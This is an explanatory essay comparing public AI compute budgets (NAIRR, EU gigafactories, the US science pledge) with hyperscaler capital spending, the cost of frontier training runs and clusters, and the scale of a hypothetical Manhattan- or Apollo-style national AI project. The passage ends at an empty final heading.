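# Can governments afford frontier-scale AI compute? Public budgets against private capital spending

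## The argument, and what companies and governments spend

Building frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, takes very large computations on specialised chips. The chips sit in data centres, the biggest of which draw as much electricity as a city, and private companies own nearly all of them. *Compute* means computing power, and *public compute* is the part that a government owns, funds or allocates. It consists mostly of supercomputers for scientists, though some recent programmes are specifically for AI. Those programmes cost millions of dollars, or sometimes billions, while the largest technology companies together spend hundreds of billions a year.

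From this gap some people conclude that governments could not own AI supercomputers of the size the leading companies use, even if they wanted to. Spelled out, the argument is short:

1. Building frontier AI takes compute on a certain scale.
2. Compute on that scale costs a certain sum.
3. Public budgets for AI compute are far smaller than that sum.
4. So governments cannot afford to own frontier-scale compute, or can afford it only by treating it as a national security priority.

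*Frontier-scale* means comparable in size to the largest machines or computations of the leading AI companies at the time, so a machine that qualifies one year may not qualify two years later. The exception in the conclusion usually refers to a *national project*, a government-initiated effort that concentrates a country's AI computing in one programme.

Premise 3 is the easiest to check against published figures. But it concerns what legislatures have chosen to spend, while the conclusion concerns what they could spend, so the argument also depends on the assumption that current budgets are close to that limit. Premises 1 and 2 are ambiguous because "a certain scale" and "a certain sum" can refer to at least three different purchases.

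### One run, one cluster, or parity

A *training run* is the computation that produces one AI model. It occupies many chips for weeks or months, after which they are free for other work, so a run is usually priced by its *amortised cost*, the share of the hardware's price charged to that use. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, assumes a useful life of six years for its servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for its data centres. With a six-year life, a three-month run would be charged one twenty-fourth of the price of the servers it used. A government that only needed the run could also rent the servers.

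A *cluster* is a set of many chips linked so that they can work on one task. The buyer has to finance its full price, along with the building and the power supply, and can then use it to train several models and run them for users. Keeping up with the leading companies has no fixed price, because a state must buy again every year, and buy more whenever they do.

The company spending totals that dominate this debate are a reason to doubt that a government could match the whole industry, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could buy one cluster, which costs a small fraction of the industry's yearly spending.

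### What the companies spend

*Capital expenditure*, or *capex*, is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *Hyperscalers*, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale, report it every quarter. The table shows Fitzgerald's count for four of them at the end of October 2026. *Guidance* is the forecast a company gives its investors.

| Company | Guidance for 2026 ($bn) | Spent in third quarter of 2026 ($bn) |
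|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Together | 720–740 | 210 |

The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September and would need to spend another $205 billion or more in the last three months of the year to meet their guidance. Their third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier, which puts the third quarter of 2025 at about $114 billion. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025. Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025) gives Alphabet's forecast for that year as $91 billion to $93 billion, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. Together, these figures put the two companies' 2025 spending at roughly $220 billion, not far below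 the $250 billion or so that Fitzgerald's figures imply for all four in 2024. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, likewise puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level.

These figures should be compared with care because companies count capex differently. The main difference is whether they include finance leases, which are long-term leases that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Meta includes the principal it pays on these leases in its 2026 guidance, as it stated when it first published a range of $115 billion to $135 billion. The principal is also included in the third-quarter figure of $34.91 billion in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). For Amazon's third quarter, Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, while 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, reports $75.9 billion.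 Microsoft's financial year starts in July, but the $170 billion is a calendar-year figure that its chief financial officer gave to analysts, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

Capex figures may leave out some spending altogether. Meta owns a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's fifth of the cost will appear in its capex.

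Other things push the totals up without adding to anyone's AI compute. The totals are worldwide and cover all the long-lived assets the companies buy. D'Innocenzio notes that Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites. About two-thirds of Amazon's third-quarter spending, $51.1 billion, went to its cloud division, Amazon Web Services. Higher prices also raise the totals. When Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, named the higher cost of memory chips as the main reason, so a good part of the extra $20 billion buys the same machines at a higher price.

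Still, AI accounts for most of the recent growth. Amazon attributed a $50.7 billion rise in its purchases of property and equipment in 2025 primarily to AI, and Amazon (2026) gave the same explanation for a further $94.8 billion rise in the twelve months to September 2026. Herrera describes the four companies' spending as mostly for data centres. The $720–740 billion therefore seems to be a fair upper bound on the four firms' yearly spending on AI compute, and not wildly above the actual amount.

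The companies are also straining to pay. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, turned negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capex came to 121% of the cash from its operations, and that the company sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes. Over twelve months, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. None of them plans to stop, and Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027. Fitzgerald considers a joint total of a trillion dollars likely.

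The companies can raise the money because they expect customers to pay for the result. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft for compute between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. So a hyperscaler's capex is partly the cost of a rental business, and one of the leading AI developers reaches the frontier partly by renting. A government could in principle rent too, so the argument's conclusion depends heavily on the word "own".

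### Stargate: the headline and the buildings

The most quoted figure in the debate is the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, a data-centre venture of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The three companies announced it at the White House in January 2025, alongside President Trump, with a planned size of 10 gigawatts. A *gigawatt* (GW) is a unit of electrical power that the industry uses to state the size of its largest sites. Despite the White House announcement, the money is private and companies own the equipment.

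In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment over the next three years. It expected to secure the full commitment by the end of the year, ahead of schedule. Most of this came from an agreement with Oracle for up to 4.5 GW, worth more than $300 billion over five years.

Much less was operating seven months later. In *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Epoch AI used satellite images and company disclosures and found 0.6 GW operating in April 2026, all of it at Abilene, Texas. Plans for the seven US sites totaled more than 9 GW by 2029, so under 7% of the planned capacity was running. Epoch AI estimates that even this share provides half a million *H100-equivalents*, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The full 9 GW would provide about 20 million, as much as all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025.

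| Site | Operating, April 2026 (GW) | Planned (GW) | Expected completion | Owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 0.6 | 1.2 | Third quarter of 2026 | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 0 | 2.0 | Late 2028 | Oracle |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 0 | 2.2 | Late 2028 | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | 0 | 1.2 | Late 2028 | SoftBank |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 0 | 1.3 | Late 2028 | Oracle |
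| Saline Township, Michigan | 0 | 1.4 | Late 2028 | Oracle |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 0 | Under 0.3 | Unknown | SoftBank |

OpenAI is the user at all seven sites but owns none of the hardware. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* suggests that this was not its first choice. The article relays reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, based on three sources who had been involved in the project. By their account, more than a year after the announcement the joint venture had hired nobody and was not developing any data centres, because the partners could not agree on who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not back projects of that size from a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. It went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate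 deal with each. It also missed its goal of locking in 10 GW through them by the end of 2025, although it had said in September that it was ahead of schedule.

The two accounts are compatible, because the three-way company stalled while construction went ahead under the two-way deals. Epoch AI found activity at all seven sites and judged that there was enough time to finish by 2029, but warned that plans can change after building starts. OpenAI had already dropped a planned expansion of Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took up a 0.9 GW site next door.

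Stargate is an awkward example for the affordability argument. The $500 billion is planned spending over several years, so it isn't directly comparable to what a government spends in one year. The reported trouble with lenders concerned OpenAI's credit, and a large, solvent state would not have that problem in the same form.

### What governments have budgeted

Public sums are labelled by the stage they have reached, and these labels matter more than they do for companies. A government may *announce* money, an agency may *request* it, and a committee may *recommend* it, but it becomes an *appropriation* only when the legislature authorises the spending. A body may then *commit* the money to a recipient. Sums often shrink between the early stages and the later ones.

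The main US programme of public compute for AI research is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion for it over six years, but the pilot that launched in January 2024 was much smaller. According to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Departments Of Commerce and Justice, Science, And Related Agencies*, the Senate's appropriations committee recommended $30 million for NAIRR in the financial year 2026 out of $9 billion for the NSF as a whole, or a third of one per cent. The committee also asked the NSF for a briefing on what the "full realization" of the task force's plan would need.

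*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up a permanent operations centre for NAIRR. This money, about $7 million a year, is committed, but it pays for coordination, a national portal, training and user support. Federal, academic and private providers supply the computing, and NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners in the pilot. The NAIRR budget lines therefore understate the compute that researchers get, by an amount that depends on what the partners contribute. About 900 research teams and educators had used the pilot by the time of the award.

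NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for $655 million for AI of every kind, from basic research and education to data and computing infrastructure, so compute would get only part of the money. The $5 billion that the White House pledged in July 2026 for AI in science will also pay for research awards and datasets as well as facilities. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that this money would come out of the NSF, NASA and other federal agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Kratsios also expected federal research funding overall to fall in 2027, so the pledge redirects existing science money more than it adds to it.

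Europe has gone further, at least in its plans. By late 2025 EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, had selected 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing sites with AI-ready machines and support for start-ups and researchers. These are not frontier-scale and were not designed to be. In July 2026 the EU opened a call for up to seven "gigafactories", which are meant to come closer and to train next-generation models on infrastructure under European control. They should be working by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). The plan relies on €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors. Firm commitments reportedly total about €1 billion. If all €30 billion arrived and were split equally among seven sites, each would get a little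 over €4 billion.

### Days of capex

The midpoint of the four companies' capex guidance is $730 billion a year, or $2 billion a day. At that rate, their spending would match the EU's €10 billion ($11.4 billion) in less than six days and the $30 million for the NAIRR pilot in about 22 minutes.

| Public sum | Amount | Status | Period | Equivalent in the four firms' capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR task force plan | $2.6bn | Proposed, 2023 | Six years | 31 hours |
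| NAIRR pilot | $30m | Recommended by Senate committee | One year | 22 minutes |
| NAIRR operations centre | $35m | Committed | Five years | 25 minutes |
| AI across the NSF | $655m | Requested | One year | 8 hours |
| US pledge for AI in science | $5bn | Announced | Not stated | 2.5 days |
| EU gigafactories, public share | €10bn | Announced | Several years | Under 6 days |
| EU gigafactories, firm commitments | €1bn | Reportedly committed | Several years | 14 hours |

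Premise 3 looks secure on these figures if the goal is for governments to match the companies' spending. Every row in the table is less than a sixtieth of the companies' yearly total, and spreading the multi-year sums over the years they cover would widen the gap. The two counts of Amazon's third-quarter spending differ by $2.8 billion, which is more than the NAIRR task force requested in total over six years.

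The ratio of public to private spending depends heavily on which companies are counted. The worldwide spending of four companies is a poor comparison for one public machine, because it includes things a state cluster would not need, such as Amazon's robots and cloud services for other businesses. Meta is a fairer comparison, as a single company that trains its own large models. The EU's €10 billion equals about 30 days of Meta's spending, at the $140 billion midpoint of its guidance, compared with six days of the four companies' spending. However, the four-company total leaves out Oracle and SoftBank, which own the Stargate hardware, so total private spending is more than $730 billion.

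The days-of-capex figure also doesn't measure what a government could raise. It compares two spending decisions, and a small public budget may reflect either a lack of money or a low priority. In the NSF's case, some evidence suggests low priority. The same request that puts $655 million towards AI in 2027 asks for $900 million to build one Antarctic icebreaker, which is thirty times what the Senate committee recommended for the NAIRR pilot.

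## What a frontier training run and a frontier cluster cost

A single frontier training run can cost about a hundred million dollars, while a site that draws a gigawatt costs tens of billions.

### How Epoch AI prices a run

The method behind most of the figures below comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a study by the research group Epoch AI. They start from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, and charge the run only for the value that this hardware loses while the run occupies it. AI hardware loses value mainly because better hardware appears, so they tie depreciation to the pace of improvement in chips. On their figures, hardware is worth about 72% of its price after a year. For a single run they use an approximation:

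amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value. A three-month run uses up about 8% of the hardware's value, roughly twice the 4% implied by a six-year accounting life. Electricity is an additional cost.

Cottier and colleagues counted staff costs separately, and for only four models. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the cost of developing those models, computing hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%.

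The final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million in hardware and energy by this method. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues expected this because large developers own their chips or rent them on private terms.

The cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year from 2016. Extrapolating from GPT-4, the study projected that they would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a later Epoch AI estimate that costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020. The same extrapolation at that rate gives nearly $5 billion, so the projection depends heavily on the years used to estimate growth.

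The 2024 study used models published up to the end of 2023, so it is now more useful as a record of past costs than as a guide to current ones. Epoch AI's newest figures cover all of a developer's compute spending, not only final training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

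### A worked example

The example here is a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training achieves less, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assume 40% of the theoretical rate, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

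The $2 hourly rate per chip is an assumption, but it can be checked against the price of a cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski put 100,000 chips at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip including its share of the other equipment. Over four years of constant use, that comes to $0.86–1.43 an hour, and electricity adds about ten cents. An owner would therefore pay around $1.00–1.50 an hour, so a $2 rate leaves a margin for idle time and profit for a company renting out the chips. The run would take 29 days on such a cluster.

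The result also fits one of the few developer statements about training costs. Anthropic told Willison (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

The $140 million excludes experiments, failed runs and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the total compute used to develop a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, which would make it $170–560 million here. Adding staff in the proportions they found brings the total to between $240 million and $1.1 billion. Those proportions come from GPT-4 and other models from the same period or earlier, and experiments probably take a larger share now.

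### Buying the whole cluster

Woodward and Rogoyski price 100,000 chips at $3–5 billion and a 1-gigawatt site at close to $40 billion. The 100,000 chips need 130–180 megawatts of power. Woodward and Rogoyski took their prices partly from a consultancy, so other estimates are a useful check.

- The investment research firm Bernstein's cost shares, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, imply a total of a little over $30 billion.
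- Epoch AI estimates $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. This is per gigawatt delivered to the servers. A site that draws 1 GW in total costs less, because cooling and power conversion take part of the supply.
- Foxconn, which assembles servers, estimates up to $47 billion for a site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The 3,557 server racks alone would cost about $32 billion.

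So $40 billion is a reasonable middle figure. The four hyperscalers spend that much on capex in 20 days, and the EU's €10 billion for gigafactories would cover a little over a quarter of it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the costs of a frontier training run and a frontier cluster in 2023 dollars. The figures from GPT-5 onwards were predictions, and the labels refer to steps in cost, not to the products OpenAI later sold under similar names.

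| Model generation | Training run | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10,000–100,000 | $100,000–1 million |
| GPT-3 | $1–10 million | $10–100 million |
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | Over $1 trillion |

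Belfield estimates that a cluster typically costs about ten times as much as a training run. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 give a ratio of 20, and the worked example gives 22 to 36. Much of the difference comes from the length of the run. At Epoch AI's rate of depreciation, hardware loses a twentieth of its value in about two months and a tenth in almost four.

The best public data on clusters that companies and governments have built come from Pilz and colleagues, who compiled details of 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, mostly from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of notable AI models. The hardware cost of the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and their performance by a factor of 2.5. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by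 Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips, needed 300 megawatts of power and used about $7 billion of hardware. The $7 billion excludes the building and any power plant.

If the trend continues, the leading system will have a little over $20 billion of hardware at the end of 2026 and $200 billion in June 2030, when it will need 9 GW of power. A cluster of 100,000 chips is already far smaller than the leading systems, as Woodward and Rogoyski count about 550,000 newer chips in Colossus 2.

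Ownership changed just as quickly. Companies held less than 40% of the computing performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of Colossus's performance. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably higher. The cost figures are also rough, and Pilz and colleagues expect nine in ten to be within a factor of three of the actual cost.

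Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, and growth doesn't seem to have slowed since. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in June 2026, uses a slightly different measure, the record capacity of a single data centre, and gives a doubling time of seven months.

### The yearly bill for a gigawatt

$40 billion spread over four years is $10 billion a year. A site that draws 1 GW around the clock uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which costs about $0.5 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour, a price within the $50–80 range in the broker Groww's newsletter *Everything that is built around the chips*. The total is about $10.5 billion a year before staff and maintenance.

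Dearer electricity would not change this much. Foxconn's estimate for power is $1.3 billion a year, which would raise the total by less than a tenth. The life of the hardware matters far more:

- Over six years, the life Alphabet assumes for its servers, the capital charge falls to $6.7 billion a year.
- Over three years it rises to $13.3 billion. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses three years because data-centre chips often last no longer.

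Dividing by four is crude because it writes off the buildings as fast as the chips and ignores interest and the return that investors expect. Epoch AI accounts for both by charging 24% of the price of the servers and 13% of the price of the facilities each year. Applied to Epoch AI's own $44 billion, these rates give about $9 billion a year, so the two errors roughly cancel out.

The owner faces this bill for as long as it wants to keep a gigawatt cluster up to date, because chips wear out and newer ones do more work with the same electricity. In the leading systems that Pilz and colleagues studied, performance per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a chip bought four years later would do more than six times as much work.

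The $10.5 billion a year buys a constant gigawatt, which will be frontier-scale only for a while, so keeping up with the leaders costs more. If the performance of leading machines keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a machine that matches the best one on its opening day will have 16% of the leader's performance after two years and under 3% after four. By then, if costs keep growing 1.9-fold a year, a new leading machine would cost 13 times as much as the old one did.

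### What is getting cheaper

The cost of reaching a given level of ability is falling fast, and evidence now suggests that even frontier models may need smaller training runs than the trend implied. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Based on the worked example, the compute for each of these runs would cost less than $140 million, far less than the billion-dollar run that Epoch AI projected for the start of 2027.

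*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves through trial and feedback. A reply to that post points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. The billion-dollar projection could still prove right for the industry's biggest run, but it no longer looks like the minimum cost of a model at or near the frontier.

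However, a government could not count on training a model as cheaply as Anthropic does. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. A state without those algorithms would need more compute for the same result. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that money alone does not buy the leading laboratories' know-how.

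The cost of using AI has fallen even more steeply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score. Two years later, it is falling less than fivefold a year.

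These are the costs of running models, so they don't apply directly to training. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given result in training about every eight months. They say that reproducing a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million in 2026.

More efficient algorithms do not necessarily make frontier training cheaper. When an algorithm halves the compute needed for a given result, a developer can train the same model for half the money or a better model for the same money, and competition favours the better model. Total spending can therefore rise even as the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls, as has happened at Anthropic. A government willing to stay a year or two behind the frontier benefits from the falling cost, but one that insists on parity has to match budgets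 that are growing three- or fourfold a year.

### What the companies use their compute for

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, enough for about 285 runs at $140 million each. Twenty such runs would take 7% of the money. The rest has to cover experiments, serving users, and any larger runs.

It is hard to establish from outside how a lab divides its compute among different uses. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now includes compute allocation among the measurements it wants the public to follow. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want independent auditors to verify such disclosures. Their sample form assigns 64% of compute to research on making models more capable and 19% to serving customers, but these figures are only illustrative.

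Older data also suggest that a final training run needs only a modest part of a large cluster. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. At that ratio, a tenth of Colossus, or roughly $700 million of hardware, would have been enough for one of the largest runs of early 2025, though not for the experiments leading up to it.

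The hyperscalers' totals are even further from the cost of building models. Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI guesses that their AI laboratories use only about half of it. Much of the rest serves Google's cloud customers and the systems that recommend content to users. A government that trained models only to study them could do without most of that compute, but it would still need compute for experiments, the cost for which there is the least public evidence.

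## Could a state pay at national security priority?

The argument's exception for national security priority usually comes with a comparison to the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. That comparison can be roughly checked, because records of both programmes' spending survive and two researchers have calculated how many chips the same share of the economy would buy.

In the Epoch AI study *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) model a US national project whose spending on compute, as a share of GDP, is similar to peak spending on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They assume that the money and political support are available, and neither recommend nor predict such a project.

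### From a share of GDP to a training run

The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of US GDP, which is about $122 billion a year today. Berg and Ho use 0.8%, or $244 billion, for Apollo, but this is their figure for all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives Apollo's own peak as 0.4%, in 1966, when the programme took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion. Those numbers put NASA as a whole at about 0.6%. At the same share of GDP, the Moon programme alone would therefore cost about as much as the Manhattan Project today, and $244 billion is a generous figure for "Apollo-level" spending.

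Berg and Ho spend the $244 billion every year for three years, starting from the H100's price-performance of 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar, and then use all the chips for one run of 100 days:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244bn × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up the three years of purchases, with each year's chips doing 30% more computation per dollar than the previous year's. The chips run at 40% of their theoretical rate, and the final 2 reflects training with 8-bit numbers, which is twice as fast as training with the 16-bit numbers used for the price-performance figure.

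Berg and Ho's cross-check starts from Nvidia's sales. AI hardware already in the United States was worth about $99 billion after depreciation, and on current trends companies would add about $230 billion a year. That comes to 27 million H100-equivalents, which they convert to 3 × 10²⁹ operations over 100 days. With their own assumptions about speed and precision, the total is closer to 2 × 10²⁹, their main result. A run of that size would be about 500 times larger than any before July 2025 and would arrive at the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of trend.

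The cross-check also projects that US companies would buy about as much compute without a national project, so the project might not need $244 billion a year of new public money. It would mostly concentrate compute that companies would buy anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year, half of the total gain. If the government could use the companies' chips for 100 days, it would not have to buy them. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, renting 27 million H100-equivalents for the run would cost about $130 billion, compared with $732 billion for three years of purchases. The real price would be higher, because renting every AI chip in the country would drive up the rate.

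Berg and Ho list several reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, might trigger such a project and cut off its chip supply at the same time. A sudden increase in demand would raise prices. Developers also scale up through a series of experiments and smaller trial runs, which take time however much money there is.

### The model against 2026

The four hyperscalers' spending has since risen to $730 billion for 2026, which is three times the Apollo benchmark of $244 billion and almost exactly what Berg and Ho allotted to their whole three-year project. The table uses the US GDP that their figures imply, $30.5 trillion, which is probably a little low for 2026.

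| Yearly sum | $bn | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt site | 40 | 0.13% |
| Manhattan Project's peak share | 122 | 0.4% |
| Berg and Ho's Apollo-era share | 244 | 0.8% |
| Four hyperscalers' capex, 2026 | 730 | 2.4% |
| US defence request, fiscal 2027 | 1,500 | 4.9% |

So Apollo-level priority would no longer be enough to match the hyperscalers. A state would have to spend three times as much and sustain it for years, whereas the historical programmes peaked only briefly. It would also start behind the four companies, whose cumulative capex Fitzgerald puts at over $2 trillion. Yet a frightened government could afford even 2.4% of GDP. The United States borrowed more than 60% of its GDP during the Second World War, according to *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

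Apollo-level spending is too little to match the industry's total capex, but that may be the wrong target, since much of that capex pays for services that a national project wouldn't need. The same sum would pay for six one-gigawatt sites a year, much more than one leading cluster would take. The largest planned Stargate site is 2.2 GW. Matching today's models would also take far less compute than the training run Berg and Ho describe, which is over a thousand times larger than the runs behind most of the Claude models released in 2026.

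Electricity looks like a bigger obstacle than it did in 2025. Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average draw, and thought that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. Epoch AI later estimated that Stargate would run 20 million H100-equivalents on 9 GW, which implies that 27 million would need about 12 GW. Berg and Ho also counted on 3.4 GW at Abilene, where Stargate now plans 1.2 GW. But they assumed that the government would use emergency powers to speed up construction, and it has begun to prepare for that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* describes orders from March and April 2026 that extend such powers to grid equipment and natural gas infrastructure.

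The timetable has slipped regardless, because no such project has started. Three years of purchases beginning in 2027 would run to the end of 2029.

### What the defence budget says about capacity

The president requested $1.5 trillion for defence in the financial year 2027, 42% more than the year before, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request*. The increase alone is about $440 billion, nearly twice the $244 billion. The $1.5 trillion is only a request, and more than $400 billion of it depends on Congress passing a separate budget bill. But the administration evidently believes that the country can pay this much.

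Little of this willingness seems to extend to public compute. In the same request, the administration sought $1.2 billion to run and upgrade several supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, while proposing to cut the National Science Foundation by 55%. The request for all non-defence accounts totalled $660 billion, less than the four companies' capex. A sixth of the defence request would cover the Apollo-level sum, but the Pentagon plans to spend that money on other things, including replacing munitions after the war with Iran.

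### Who would pay for a US project

In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecast some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily. The companies would have roughly the same relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin have.

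His forecasts about private money have held up well. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, which seemed extravagant at the time, and the four hyperscalers' capex alone now exceeds that. His political forecast, which runs to 2028, has not come true so far. The US government has taken a larger role in the industry in other ways. It is now the largest shareholder of the chip-maker Intel, as Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports. The White House compares its Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science, to the Manhattan Project, but Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration touts Genesis Mission to try and win the AI race* notes that the plan is to work with industry partners.

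The best-known official proposal for a national AI programme contains almost nothing about affordability. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for human-level AI its top recommendation. According to Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies.

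Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. They want a national project but think the government would struggle to fund all of it. Hyperscaler capex, then about $300 billion a year, was already equal to almost 20% of federal discretionary spending, and security and oversight would add to the bill. They propose that private investors keep funding AI capabilities in return for profits from any models that are safe to sell, while the state pays for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors neglect. Congress could in principle appropriate the whole sum, but Harris and Harris expect it to do so only after demonstrations of AI so alarming that it would be too late to build a secure project.

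Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially, then run their research like a national laboratory and their computing like a public utility. The proposal, published in August 2026, is unrelated to a race against China. Waiting for a crash would make the companies cheaper, but the government might not gain much compute, because both companies rent much of their hardware on long contracts. It could acquire the talent and the models along with a very large bill for those contracts.

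### Why there may never be one

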